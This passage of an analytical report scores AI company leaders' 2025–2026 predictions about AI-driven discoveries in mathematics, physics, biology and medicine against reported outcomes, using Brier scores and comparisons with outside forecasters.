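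This may be temporary. Tao explained most of the Jacobian counterexample within two days of its announcement, and Rubinstein has already posted a draft guide to the methods in the Riemann proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland as saying there was much work to do on the details and he couldn't wait to start. A much shorter proof may also exist. But a three-line counterexample is much easier to explain than 17 million lines of code, and AI companies are now producing proofs faster than specialists can read them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the companies are doing only one part of the job.

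It is also hard to tell how original a proof is until somebody understands it. Stephen Miller could object to Astra's sphere-packing paper in August because he read it and recognized his own argument. If Claude borrowed the central step of the Riemann proof from an obscure paper, that paper's author would have to find the step in Alpöge's code before objecting.

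## Checking the claims about biology, medicine and physics

Most of the leaders' best evidence comes from mathematics, but the discoveries that would matter most to the public are in other fields. In an October 2026 interview with Matthew Berman, Sam Altman pointed to AI's progress on difficult mathematics problems and said he expected similar methods to help researchers generate knowledge in biology, materials science and energy, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*. He also hoped that AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years. OpenAI had made a similar argument in May, when it announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

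### The argument from mathematics

The argument needs three premises, though its supporters usually leave out the third:

1. AI systems have solved hard open problems in mathematics.
2. The methods that solved them also work in other sciences.
3. The work that these methods speed up is what holds those sciences back.

If all three are true, discoveries in biology, materials and energy should soon follow.

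The first premise is true. According to their users, AI systems had done most of the work on Lean-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis by late November 2026.

The second premise is partly true. AI systems can make many attempts at a proof because checking each one is quick. Even the enormous Riemann proof took one checker less than half an hour. Developers also use quick checks in training, rewarding a model for answers that a program can confirm. A model can suggest a thousand ideas in biology just as easily, but to test them, somebody has to make the molecules, grow the cells and wait for the results.

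Protein design is one of the parts of biology most like mathematics, because a laboratory can make a small protein and soon find out whether it binds to its target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models achieved hit rates of over 20% across 15 targets, with minimal human involvement after the first prompt. At a rate of 20%, a batch of ten designs would have an 89% chance of containing at least one that binds. But the rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so for some targets a batch of ten would probably contain none. These are the company's own figures, and researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively. A protein that binds to its target may still fail as a drug for many other reasons.

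AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better evidence that AI can succeed in biology. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a Scripps News article that carries CNN reporting, points out that AlphaFold learned from a specialized dataset that scientists had collected over decades. Few other questions in biology have comparable data.

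The third premise is the weakest. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that "biology is not maths." He said a robot would eventually have to do the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that robotics wasn't really close to this. Anthropic accepts that AI can't do everything alone, and says it is investing in ways for its agents to operate physical devices safely.

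AI can make research faster without doing the experiments. Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with four weeks of planning and analysis followed by six weeks in the laboratory. If AI made the planning and analysis instant, the project would take 60 weeks instead of 100, a useful but not revolutionary gain. If AI also chose experiments so well that three rounds were enough, the project would take 18 weeks, making it more than five times faster. Simulations could replace some rounds where scientists know the underlying laws and have enough computing power.

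So a large speed-up is possible, but it depends mostly on how many experiments AI can make unnecessary, and success in mathematics provides little evidence about that. Altman made a similar concession when he said that future models might identify new materials if they had enough computing power and real-world data. The argument from mathematics should therefore be strongest in theoretical physics, where researchers can check much of their work by calculation, and weakest in medicine, where they have to test drugs on people.

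### A formula for gluons

One of the best-documented AI contributions to theoretical physics in 2026 fits this pattern. In February, the physicists Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger released the preprint *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* with Kevin Weil of OpenAI. Gluons are the particles that carry the force inside atomic nuclei. An amplitude is a number that physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision between gluons is.

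Each gluon has a helicity, which is positive or negative depending on whether it spins along or against its direction of motion. Textbooks give an argument that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. The researchers noticed that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions were extremely complicated and rapidly became more so as the number of gluons increased.

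GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of GPT-5.2 then produced a proof in about 12 hours. The human researchers checked the formula against a standard method for building amplitudes step by step, and against a rule about what happens when one particle's energy approaches zero.

The AI contributed substantially by finding the general formula and proving it. People chose the problem, realized that the usual argument had a gap and calculated the examples the model worked from. Two of the five authors had positions at OpenAI, but any specialist can repeat the checks without access to its models.

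The formula is new, but it follows from a theory that physicists already accept, so it isn't "new physics" in the usual sense. The special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time. It can't occur with real particles in ordinary spacetime, so no collider will measure this amplitude. Theorists study such cases because they can reveal structure in the theory. The result supports the second premise only for a part of physics that is very close to mathematics.

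OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, which also describes gluons, would be far more important than the February preprint if correct. But its proof is still private, so it is much weaker evidence than the preprint.

### Results credited to Grok

For Elon Musk's predictions to come true, Grok has to discover a useful technology or new physics. The best-known discovery credited to it is in mathematics. In January 2026 Paata Ivanisvili, who helped build the database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, reported that a test version of Grok 4.20 had taken about five minutes to find a formula for a problem he had been working on with a student. He recognized the formula as an improvement on what they had, so Grok seems to have supplied the main idea. But the formula is neither a technology nor new physics, so it doesn't fulfill Musk's predictions.

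As of early December 2026, there was no widely known case of Grok inventing a technology that people outside xAI use or finding a physical effect that established theories can't explain. An obscure example might exist, particularly of a useful technology, which could be as modest as a better component. New physics would be hard to overlook, because xAI would have good reason to publicize it and physicists would want to test it immediately.

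### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the discovery needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is in the DNA of bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic calls it ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

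In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how Anthropic's scientists asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it, and the agents could create further tasks.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 215.6 million tokens in 949 sessions. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists. OpenAI used about 600 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes.

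One agent found ART while following a tangent. Reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. Ordinary search software of this kind finds only the features its programmers specified. Nobody had told the agent to look for this pattern, so the finding is closer to an insight than FunSearch's record-breaking cap sets are.

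People did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Their tests showed that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In other researchers' published data on one phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something it doesn't use. But Constantin notes that the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs, and nobody at Anthropic knows what the system does.

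The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, though ART lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR. On the day of the announcement, Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". He also predicted "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards.

The evidence doesn't justify that reaction. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing". In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and said they deserved further study. Both comments could be right even if ART turns out to be useless as a tool.

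The scientists may also have contributed more than "high-level direction." Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the preprint are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Scientists with that background know which enzymes are worth searching for and which of 19 reports to test first.

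### The Copenhagen group's account

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that he and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had already found the same system. ElDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports that they identified the sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons", but hadn't published them. Mestre had used Claude extensively in his doctoral research, and says it had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

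Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work. "I cannot demonstrate that," he told CNN. He suggests that the model's training data may have included information about his work, but thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew something about these sequences and guided the search more than they admitted. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Two groups could also have found the same pattern independently, because the DNA was in public databases. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had described a similar but distinct system, which suggests that several researchers were looking in the same area.

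Anthropic could test whether Claude needed Mestre's data by giving the same instructions and database to a model trained before he uploaded his work. If that model also found ART, a leak wouldn't be needed to explain Claude's discovery. A failure would prove little, because the older model might be less capable. The transcripts of the search can't settle the question either, because a model that had learned about the repeats in training might still appear to notice them for the first time.

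Mestre also says ART is nothing like CRISPR. He identifies the enzymes as retrons, a known kind of reverse transcriptase that makes DNA from an RNA template. But he agrees they might be useful for editing genes, possibly several at once. So he disagrees with Anthropic more about how the system works and who found it than about whether it could become a tool.

If Mestre is right about 2022, his group's work makes it more likely that the finding is correct and less likely that it needed an AI. ART would still be new to the scientific literature, because he hadn't published it. As of October 2026, no peer-reviewed paper had confirmed Anthropic's account, and the system's function was unknown, so nobody could judge its importance.

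### AI-designed drugs and Hassabis's dates

The predictions about medicine are easier to check because Demis Hassabis gave dates. Besides Google DeepMind, he runs Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up in 2021 to design drugs with AI. In 2025 he said Isomorphic's drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year. That July the company's president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune that it was preparing for human trials (Nolan, 2025).

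The trials didn't start on time. Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic still had no drug in trials in January. *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026 on 20 January. In April, Max Jaderberg, by then its president, said the company was close to testing its drugs in people but gave no firm date, according to Mugglehead. In May, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion, partly to advance its drug candidates.

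Hassabis therefore missed his first deadline, and the second is 31 December 2026. Readers can check whether he meets it by looking in public clinical trial registries for the date the first participant received a drug, since a company may register a trial well before it starts.

A year's delay is common in drug development and doesn't mean Isomorphic's drugs are bad. But Hassabis was predicting an early step at his own company, less than a year ahead, and was still too optimistic. The delay also makes his suggestion that AI could cut drug discovery from ten years to weeks look doubtful for now, since Isomorphic had been working for more than four years without starting a trial.

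Insilico Medicine has got further with rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says its software both chose the biological target and designed the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out on average about 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so only a larger trial can show whether the drug works. AI can help produce drugs that reach human trials, but according to Dubach (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-designed drug as of April 2026.

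Buntz reports in *Sam Altman says a machine for scientific discovery is closer* that Anthropic has begun its own drug-discovery programmes.

### From a candidate to an approved drug

Altman acknowledged in October that finding a treatment candidate would be only an early step, with testing and FDA review still to come. The table gives round figures for how long those later stages take. The "usual" times for the three phases of testing and the review add up to 8 years, the top of the range Amodei gave in June 2026. The "optimistic" times are guesses at how short AI might make each stage if regulators still required all of them.

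| Stage | Usual time | How AI might shorten it | Optimistic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal safety tests and manufacturing | 1.5 years | Predict which molecules are toxic or hard to make | 1 year |
| Phase 1: safety in a small group | 1.5 years | Choose better starting doses | 1 year |
| Phase 2: first evidence that it works | 2.5 years | Pick patients who are likely to respond | 1.5 years |
| Phase 3: large trial | 3 years | Find patients faster; a stronger drug needs fewer of them | 2 years |
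| Regulatory review | 1 year | Prepare and check documents | 0.5 years |
| **Total** | **9.5 years** | | **6 years** |

If AI produces a drug candidate in autumn 2028, as Altman hopes, the drug would be approved in spring 2038 at the usual pace or autumn 2034 at the optimistic one. The deadline for Amodei's "relics of the past" prediction is November 2036. For a drug to be approved by then, researchers would need the candidate by about May 2027 at the usual pace or November 2030 at the optimistic one, and they would need it earlier still for the drug to reach patients by the deadline.

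These dates also assume that the candidate works. Historically, about 8% of drugs that enter human trials have won approval. At that rate, researchers would need 28 candidates for a 90% chance of at least one approval, assuming each succeeds or fails independently. If AI doubled the success rate to 16%, they would need 14. Doctors would need many approved drugs, because cancer alone is many diseases that need different treatments.

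Amodei could reply that even the optimistic times are overestimates. If a very effective drug were delayed by only about a year, as he suggested in 2024, a candidate found in late 2035 could still meet his deadline. That might be possible for a drug that rapidly shrinks tumours, but it is very unlikely for one that prevents a slow disease such as Alzheimer's.

The same limit applies to Hassabis's claim about discovery. If finding a candidate takes ten years and AI reduces this to a few weeks, the path from first idea to approved drug falls from about 19.5 years to 9.5. Halving the time would be an enormous achievement. But if his "next decade" runs to the end of 2036, only drugs that researchers start designing by about mid-2027 would be approved by then, unless the trials also become faster.

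## Scoring the predictions against what happened

In early December 2026, most of the leaders' deadlines, including all those about curing disease, had not yet passed. Events had settled four of the scorable statements. This early record is biased in the leaders' favor, because a prediction about 2026 comes true as soon as someone makes the discovery, but nobody can call it false until 31 December.

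### The verdicts so far

A prediction worded as "likely", read as 67.5%, scores (0.675 − 1)² = 0.106 if the event happens and 0.675² = 0.456 if it doesn't. One worded as "almost certainly", read as 97%, scores 0.001 if the event happens and 0.941 if it doesn't. For open predictions, the last column gives the score if the prediction comes true, then the score if it fails.

| Statement | Reading and probability | Outcome by early December 2026 | Closes | Score |
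|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, October 2025: no GPT-6 for scientific labs before 2026 | As said; 99% | True | 31 December 2025 | 0.0001 |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | Beats the best people in most intellectual fields; 67.5% | False | 31 December 2025 | 0.456 |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" | A new fact, with the main idea from AI; 67.5% | True since January 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 0.106 |
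| Altman, June 2025: "novel insights" | A new idea that an independent specialist can explain; 67.5% | True since May 2026 at the latest | 31 December 2026 | 0.106 |
| Musk, July 2025: useful new technologies | Grok supplies the main idea and outsiders use the result; 87.5% | Open; no widely known case | 31 December 2026 | 0.016 or 0.766 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic's own definition; 67.5% | Open | 31 March 2027 | 0.106 or 0.456 |
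| Musk, July 2025: new physics | Grok finds something established theories can't explain; 97% | Open; no widely known case | 9 July 2027 | 0.001 or 0.941 |
| Amodei, June 2026: powerful AI in "a year or two" | Void if the scaling laws fail first; 67.5% | Open | Mid-2028 | 0.106 or 0.456 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI during this administration | Anthropic's own definition; 99% | Open | January 2029 | 0.0001 or 0.980 |
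| Amodei, January 2026: powerful AI "in the next few" years | Latest plausible date; 87.5% | Open | January 2031 | 0.016 or 0.766 |
| Altman, December 2025: superintelligence | Needs an agreed test; 97% | Open | December 2035 | 0.001 or 0.941 |
| Amodei, August 2026: "possible to cure most human disease" | Cures exist, even if few patients have them; 67.5% | Open | August 2036 | 0.106 or 0.456 |
| Amodei, November 2026: four kinds of illness "relics of the past" | None of the four is still common; 67.5% | Open | November 2036 | 0.106 or 0.456 |

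OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries came true almost at once. Barreto and Price had GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős problem #728 by 4 January. Altman's prediction of "novel insights" had come true by May, when outside mathematicians explained the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

Musk's 2024 prediction failed. Eight weeks before his deadline, OpenAI, which had reason to praise AI, wrote that its systems are "still spikey and face serious weaknesses". A system that beat the best people in most fields wouldn't fit that description.

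Altman's statement about GPT-6 concerned his own company's release schedule, so it is weak evidence about his foresight. The other three settled predictions have an average score of 0.222, slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. If Grok has produced no useful technology by 31 December, Musk's prediction will score 0.766 and raise the average to 0.358.

Demis Hassabis has missed two deadlines that are not in the table. He had expected Isomorphic's first clinical trial by the end of 2025. In January 2025 he also said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem and gave "a year or year and a half", as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) quotes him. Later press reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Nobody had published a solution when the eighteen months ended in July 2026, and OpenAI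 announced one that September.

This miss is hard to score because people who repeated Hassabis's claim hedged it differently. In the question *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* on the prediction market Manifold, he is reported as saying that they "would have a solution". A forecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* remembered him saying that they "might be" that close. The claim scores 0.980 with "would", would score 0.456 with "likely", and gets no score with "might". Adding it at 0.456 to the three settled predictions raises their average to 0.281, which is worse than always predicting 50%.

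### How the reading changes the score

Altman's prediction about novel insights scores 0.106 on the middle reading, which the table uses. It scores the same on the lenient reading, but he earns no credit for it because FunSearch had already met that standard when he made the prediction.

The strict reading also requires a result from outside mathematics, and independent researchers must reproduce what the AI did. Mathematics has reasonable candidates, such as the Jacobian counterexample, but the other sciences don't yet. People worked out the examples from which GPT-5.2 Pro guessed its gluon formula, and nobody knows what Anthropic's enzyme system does. There was also no widely known case of outsiders reproducing either result with the same model. If nothing changes by 31 December, Altman's score will be 0.456 under the strict reading instead of 0.106.

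Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any one human was right if "smarter" means able to answer exam questions in more subjects than any single person. But chatbots could already do that when he made the prediction.

Fair-minded scorers could disagree about whether AI has solved the Yang–Mills problem. The committee of physicists reviewing OpenAI's proof declared itself satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee published about a million lines of Lean code, so outsiders can check the theorem, though the 1,147-page explanation is still private. The proof establishes that the theory exists but does not address the mass gap, the other half of the problem. A lenient scorer might still count Yang–Mills as one of three Millennium problems that AI had solved by December, along with Navier–Stokes and the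 Riemann hypothesis, while a strict one would leave it out because the solution is incomplete. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" but guessed that the mass gap was "pretty far off".

Doubts about whether a proof is correct matter much less than doubts about the reading. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Suppose Altman's prediction depended on that proof alone, and take Maynard's figure as 98.5%. The expected score is then

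0.985 × 0.106 + 0.015 × 0.456 = 0.111

which is only 0.005 worse than if the proof were certain. Moving from the middle reading to the strict one costs him 0.35.

### Predictions that were too cautious

OpenAI's prediction of "very small discoveries" in 2026 understated what happened, even though its score of 0.106 suggests good forecasting. AI settled a famous conjecture of Erdős in May and a Millennium problem in September, and a reader who had planned for very small discoveries would have been badly unprepared for either.

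OpenAI's forecast was true, since a system that can prove a great theorem can also prove a minor one. But in the next sentence of its post, the company put "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond", and most people would conclude that it thought such discoveries unlikely in 2026. The unit distance result came more than 19 months before 2028 began. On ODNI's scale, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, with a midpoint of 32.5%. A 32.5% forecast for something that happens scores (0.325 − 1)² = 0.456, the same as a "likely" forecast for something that doesn't happen.

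Caution is a poor defence of OpenAI's post as a forecast, because governments and universities can lose as much by preparing too late as by preparing for something that never comes. OpenAI could fairly defend the post as a promise by saying that it never gave a probability for significant discoveries in 2026, and that a careful company should promise only what it is sure of.

OpenAI's researchers seem to have been surprised. The company set its model to work on all six open Millennium problems on 1 September, and the model found its Navier-Stokes proof four days later. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

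A scorer can penalise excessive caution by asking for probabilities on several events of increasing difficulty. Suppose that in late 2025 two people had forecast three events for 2026: AI proves something minor and new, AI settles a prominent open problem, and AI proves a theorem that meets Clay's description of a Millennium problem. All three happened. If one person had said 95%, 30% and 5%, and the other 95%, 60% and 20%, their average Brier scores would be 0.465 and 0.268, where lower is better. If the scorer had asked only about the minor result, the two would have tied.

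No leader gave such a ladder, but people at OpenAI made statements that fit several of its rungs. The company spoke of "very small discoveries", Altman of "very large" ones, and Park of breakthroughs. The two boldest statements came closest to what happened, but neither can be scored. A company that makes all three can quote whichever fits the outcome, so a scorer should list them together.

### OpenAI's research intern

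OpenAI announced on 6 September that "according to our measurements" it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. Brier scores don't apply to goals, but one can still ask whether OpenAI met this one.

Whether OpenAI's prediction of an AI research intern came true depends on which description of the intern is used. In October 2025 Pachocki wanted interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". In March 2026 the goal was an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks of a few days, according to a summary of Heaven's (2026) article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. It isn't clear whether "autonomous" was OpenAI's word or the journalist's. By September the intern had to do well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a researcher a few days.

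Much of the evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) concerns how heavily staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour people worked, up from less than one hour before June.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, told Fortune's readers that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each human day. The figure counts running time rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) correctly treated the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. Kahn also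 wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting, but OpenAI had said that attendance was falling at several and that one had stopped.

The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This is closer to a measure of acceleration, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over the period, which lets researchers run more experiments whether or not an agent helps them.

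The most relevant data is on how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks take a person at most one working day, which is shorter than the few days in the definition, and more complex tasks needed more steering. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

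OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If the classifier found 40 successes, 10 failures and 50 uncertain cases among 100 tasks, the reported success rate would be 40 out of 50, or 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Readers can't tell how wide the range is unless OpenAI publishes the number of uncertain cases.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself. Grading one's own prediction is a problem even for an honest person, who will find a generous definition natural because they remember what they meant.

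OpenAI could have reduced the problem in October 2025 by publishing a definition and a list of sample tasks. Outside researchers could then have graded a random selection of the agents' work. The company could have measured acceleration by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without agents and comparing how long they took. Some self-assessment is unavoidable because only OpenAI has the data. The company deserves credit for publishing the unflattering intervention rate and for warning that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures. It also wants the law to require companies to track such progress publicly.

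OpenAI has probably met its goal under the September definition, although there is little evidence for tasks lasting several days. The verdict under Pachocki's description is "plausible but unproven". OpenAI says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", which is almost exactly how Pachocki put it, but it attributes this to a "broader impression many of us have internally" and says the data is consistent with that impression.

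### What outside forecasters expected

Other forecasters predicted the answers to some similar questions, with written rules and percentages. The largest group belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

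Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or "substantially assist in solving" one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The 277 experts who replied gave median answers of 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

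The two earlier figures are close to what simple arithmetic on the past would give. People had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since Clay announced the prizes. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

From September 2025, this comes to about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert therefore gave AI about the same chance of contributing to a solution as the record implies for anyone finding one. Those figures show no sign that the median expert expected an acceleration before 2030.

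The question resolves as "yes" only if Clay recognises the solution and, where AI only assisted, a panel of five specialists agrees that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Clay can't recognise a solution until at least two years after publication, so a "yes" by the end of 2027 needed a published solution by the end of 2025. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, noticed this and gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the forecasting panel, and said that Hassabis's claim about Navier–Stokes influenced him most.

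Users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, considered several versions of the question. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) had a deadline of July 2025 and a median forecast of 1%. By November 2025, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had a forecast of 38% from 230 people. The strictest version, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median date was August 2035 when checked in August 2025, and December 2035 in June 2026, a month after the unit distance result. Fewer than 20 people had answered, and some may not have returned to update their forecasts.

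On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no | Status under its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, before July 2025 | AI solves one before July 2025 | 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | No |
| Manifold, July 2025 | AI solves one before 2030 | 31% | 0.476 | 0.096 | Open |
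| Metaculus users, August 2025 | AI solves one independently, with peer review, before 2030 | 26.8% | 0.536 | 0.072 | Open |
| Median expert, August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially assists by 2027 | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | Heading for no |
| Same | By 2030 | 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | Open |
| Same | By 2040 | 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | Open |
| Mayland, interview after the survey | By 2027 | 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | Heading for no |
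| Same | By 2030 | 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 | Open |
| Metaculus users, November 2025 | AI solves the next one | 38% | 0.384 | 0.144 | Open |
| Manifold, December 2025 | Google DeepMind's team solves Navier–Stokes by 2027 | 22% | 0.608 | 0.048 | Open |

Under the institute's rules, the experts' 10% for 2027 will almost certainly score an excellent 0.010, because Clay can't consider Navier–Stokes before September 2028. Most people would say that AI solved the problem in 2026, and on that reading the same forecast scores 0.810. Mayland has the better score under the rules but the worse one on the ordinary reading. He was forecasting what Clay would do, so he wasn't wrong about AI. The other experts' 10% may reflect doubts about AI, knowledge of Clay's two-year wait, or both. Clay may not award the prize by 2030 either. It took more than seven years to award the only prize it has given, and the same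 delay would put the Navier–Stokes award in late 2033.

The score could also depend on how much of the work the AI did. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. That would meet a requirement for substantial AI assistance, but perhaps not one for a system "operating independently".

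On mathematics, the leaders' optimistic predictions were closer to what happened than outsiders' cautious ones. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve Navier–Stokes, and his date was about two months too early. Metaculus users expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in September 2031, and a smaller group's median date for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, 33 years after Alpöge's proof. Some of that gap may again come from waiting for official recognition, but a two-year rule can't account for most of it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Clay's president said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI making any serious contribution to these problems, but OpenAI's proof appeared 15 months later.

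Some of the more optimistic experts were right that Navier–Stokes might suit AI, but not for the reason they gave, which was that the problem lends itself to numerical exploration. The successful strategy came from mathematicians who had deliberately avoided numerical simulation.

The sceptical experts also had good arguments. One wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but that these "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". This fairly described most AI results on Erdős problems in the following months, but was no longer adequate from May.

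It is too early to score the predictions about medicine. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 5% of the sales of recently approved American drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters said 45% for 2040, though they were slightly more cautious than the experts on most questions. Amodei's prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could be things of the past by 2036 is hard to reconcile with the experts' forecast for 2040, unless the cures come from something other than new drugs.

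Murphy and colleagues also asked the experts about AI in general. On average, they gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like a scenario of rapid progress, the one closest to some of the leaders' claims, and a 28% chance that it would look most like one in which AI had improved little since 2025. The results of 2026 make the slow scenario much harder to believe, at least for mathematics, but success on one kind of problem doesn't establish how AI will progress overall.

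### How little a few scores can establish

Three settled predictions are too few to show whether the leaders have any skill. If a forecaster who says "likely" is perfectly calibrated, so that 67.5% of such predictions come true, each prediction scores 0.219 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.164. It would take about 115 independent predictions to distinguish that average, by two standard errors, from the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute had 38 resolved questions for its 2022 tournament, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall.

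The predictions aren't independent either. The unit distance result confirmed both of OpenAI's predictions for 2026, though #728 had already settled one of them. If the two count as one success, the average score for the settled predictions rises from 0.222 to 0.281, and the leaders go from doing slightly better than a constant forecast of 50% to doing slightly worse.

Four of the open predictions, all from Amodei or his company, likewise amount to a single prediction about when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in February 2027, their average score would be 0.057. If it still hadn't arrived by January 2031, the average would be 0.664, assuming the scaling laws had held long enough for his June 2026 prediction to still apply. Either result could be mistaken for four separate pieces of evidence about his judgement.

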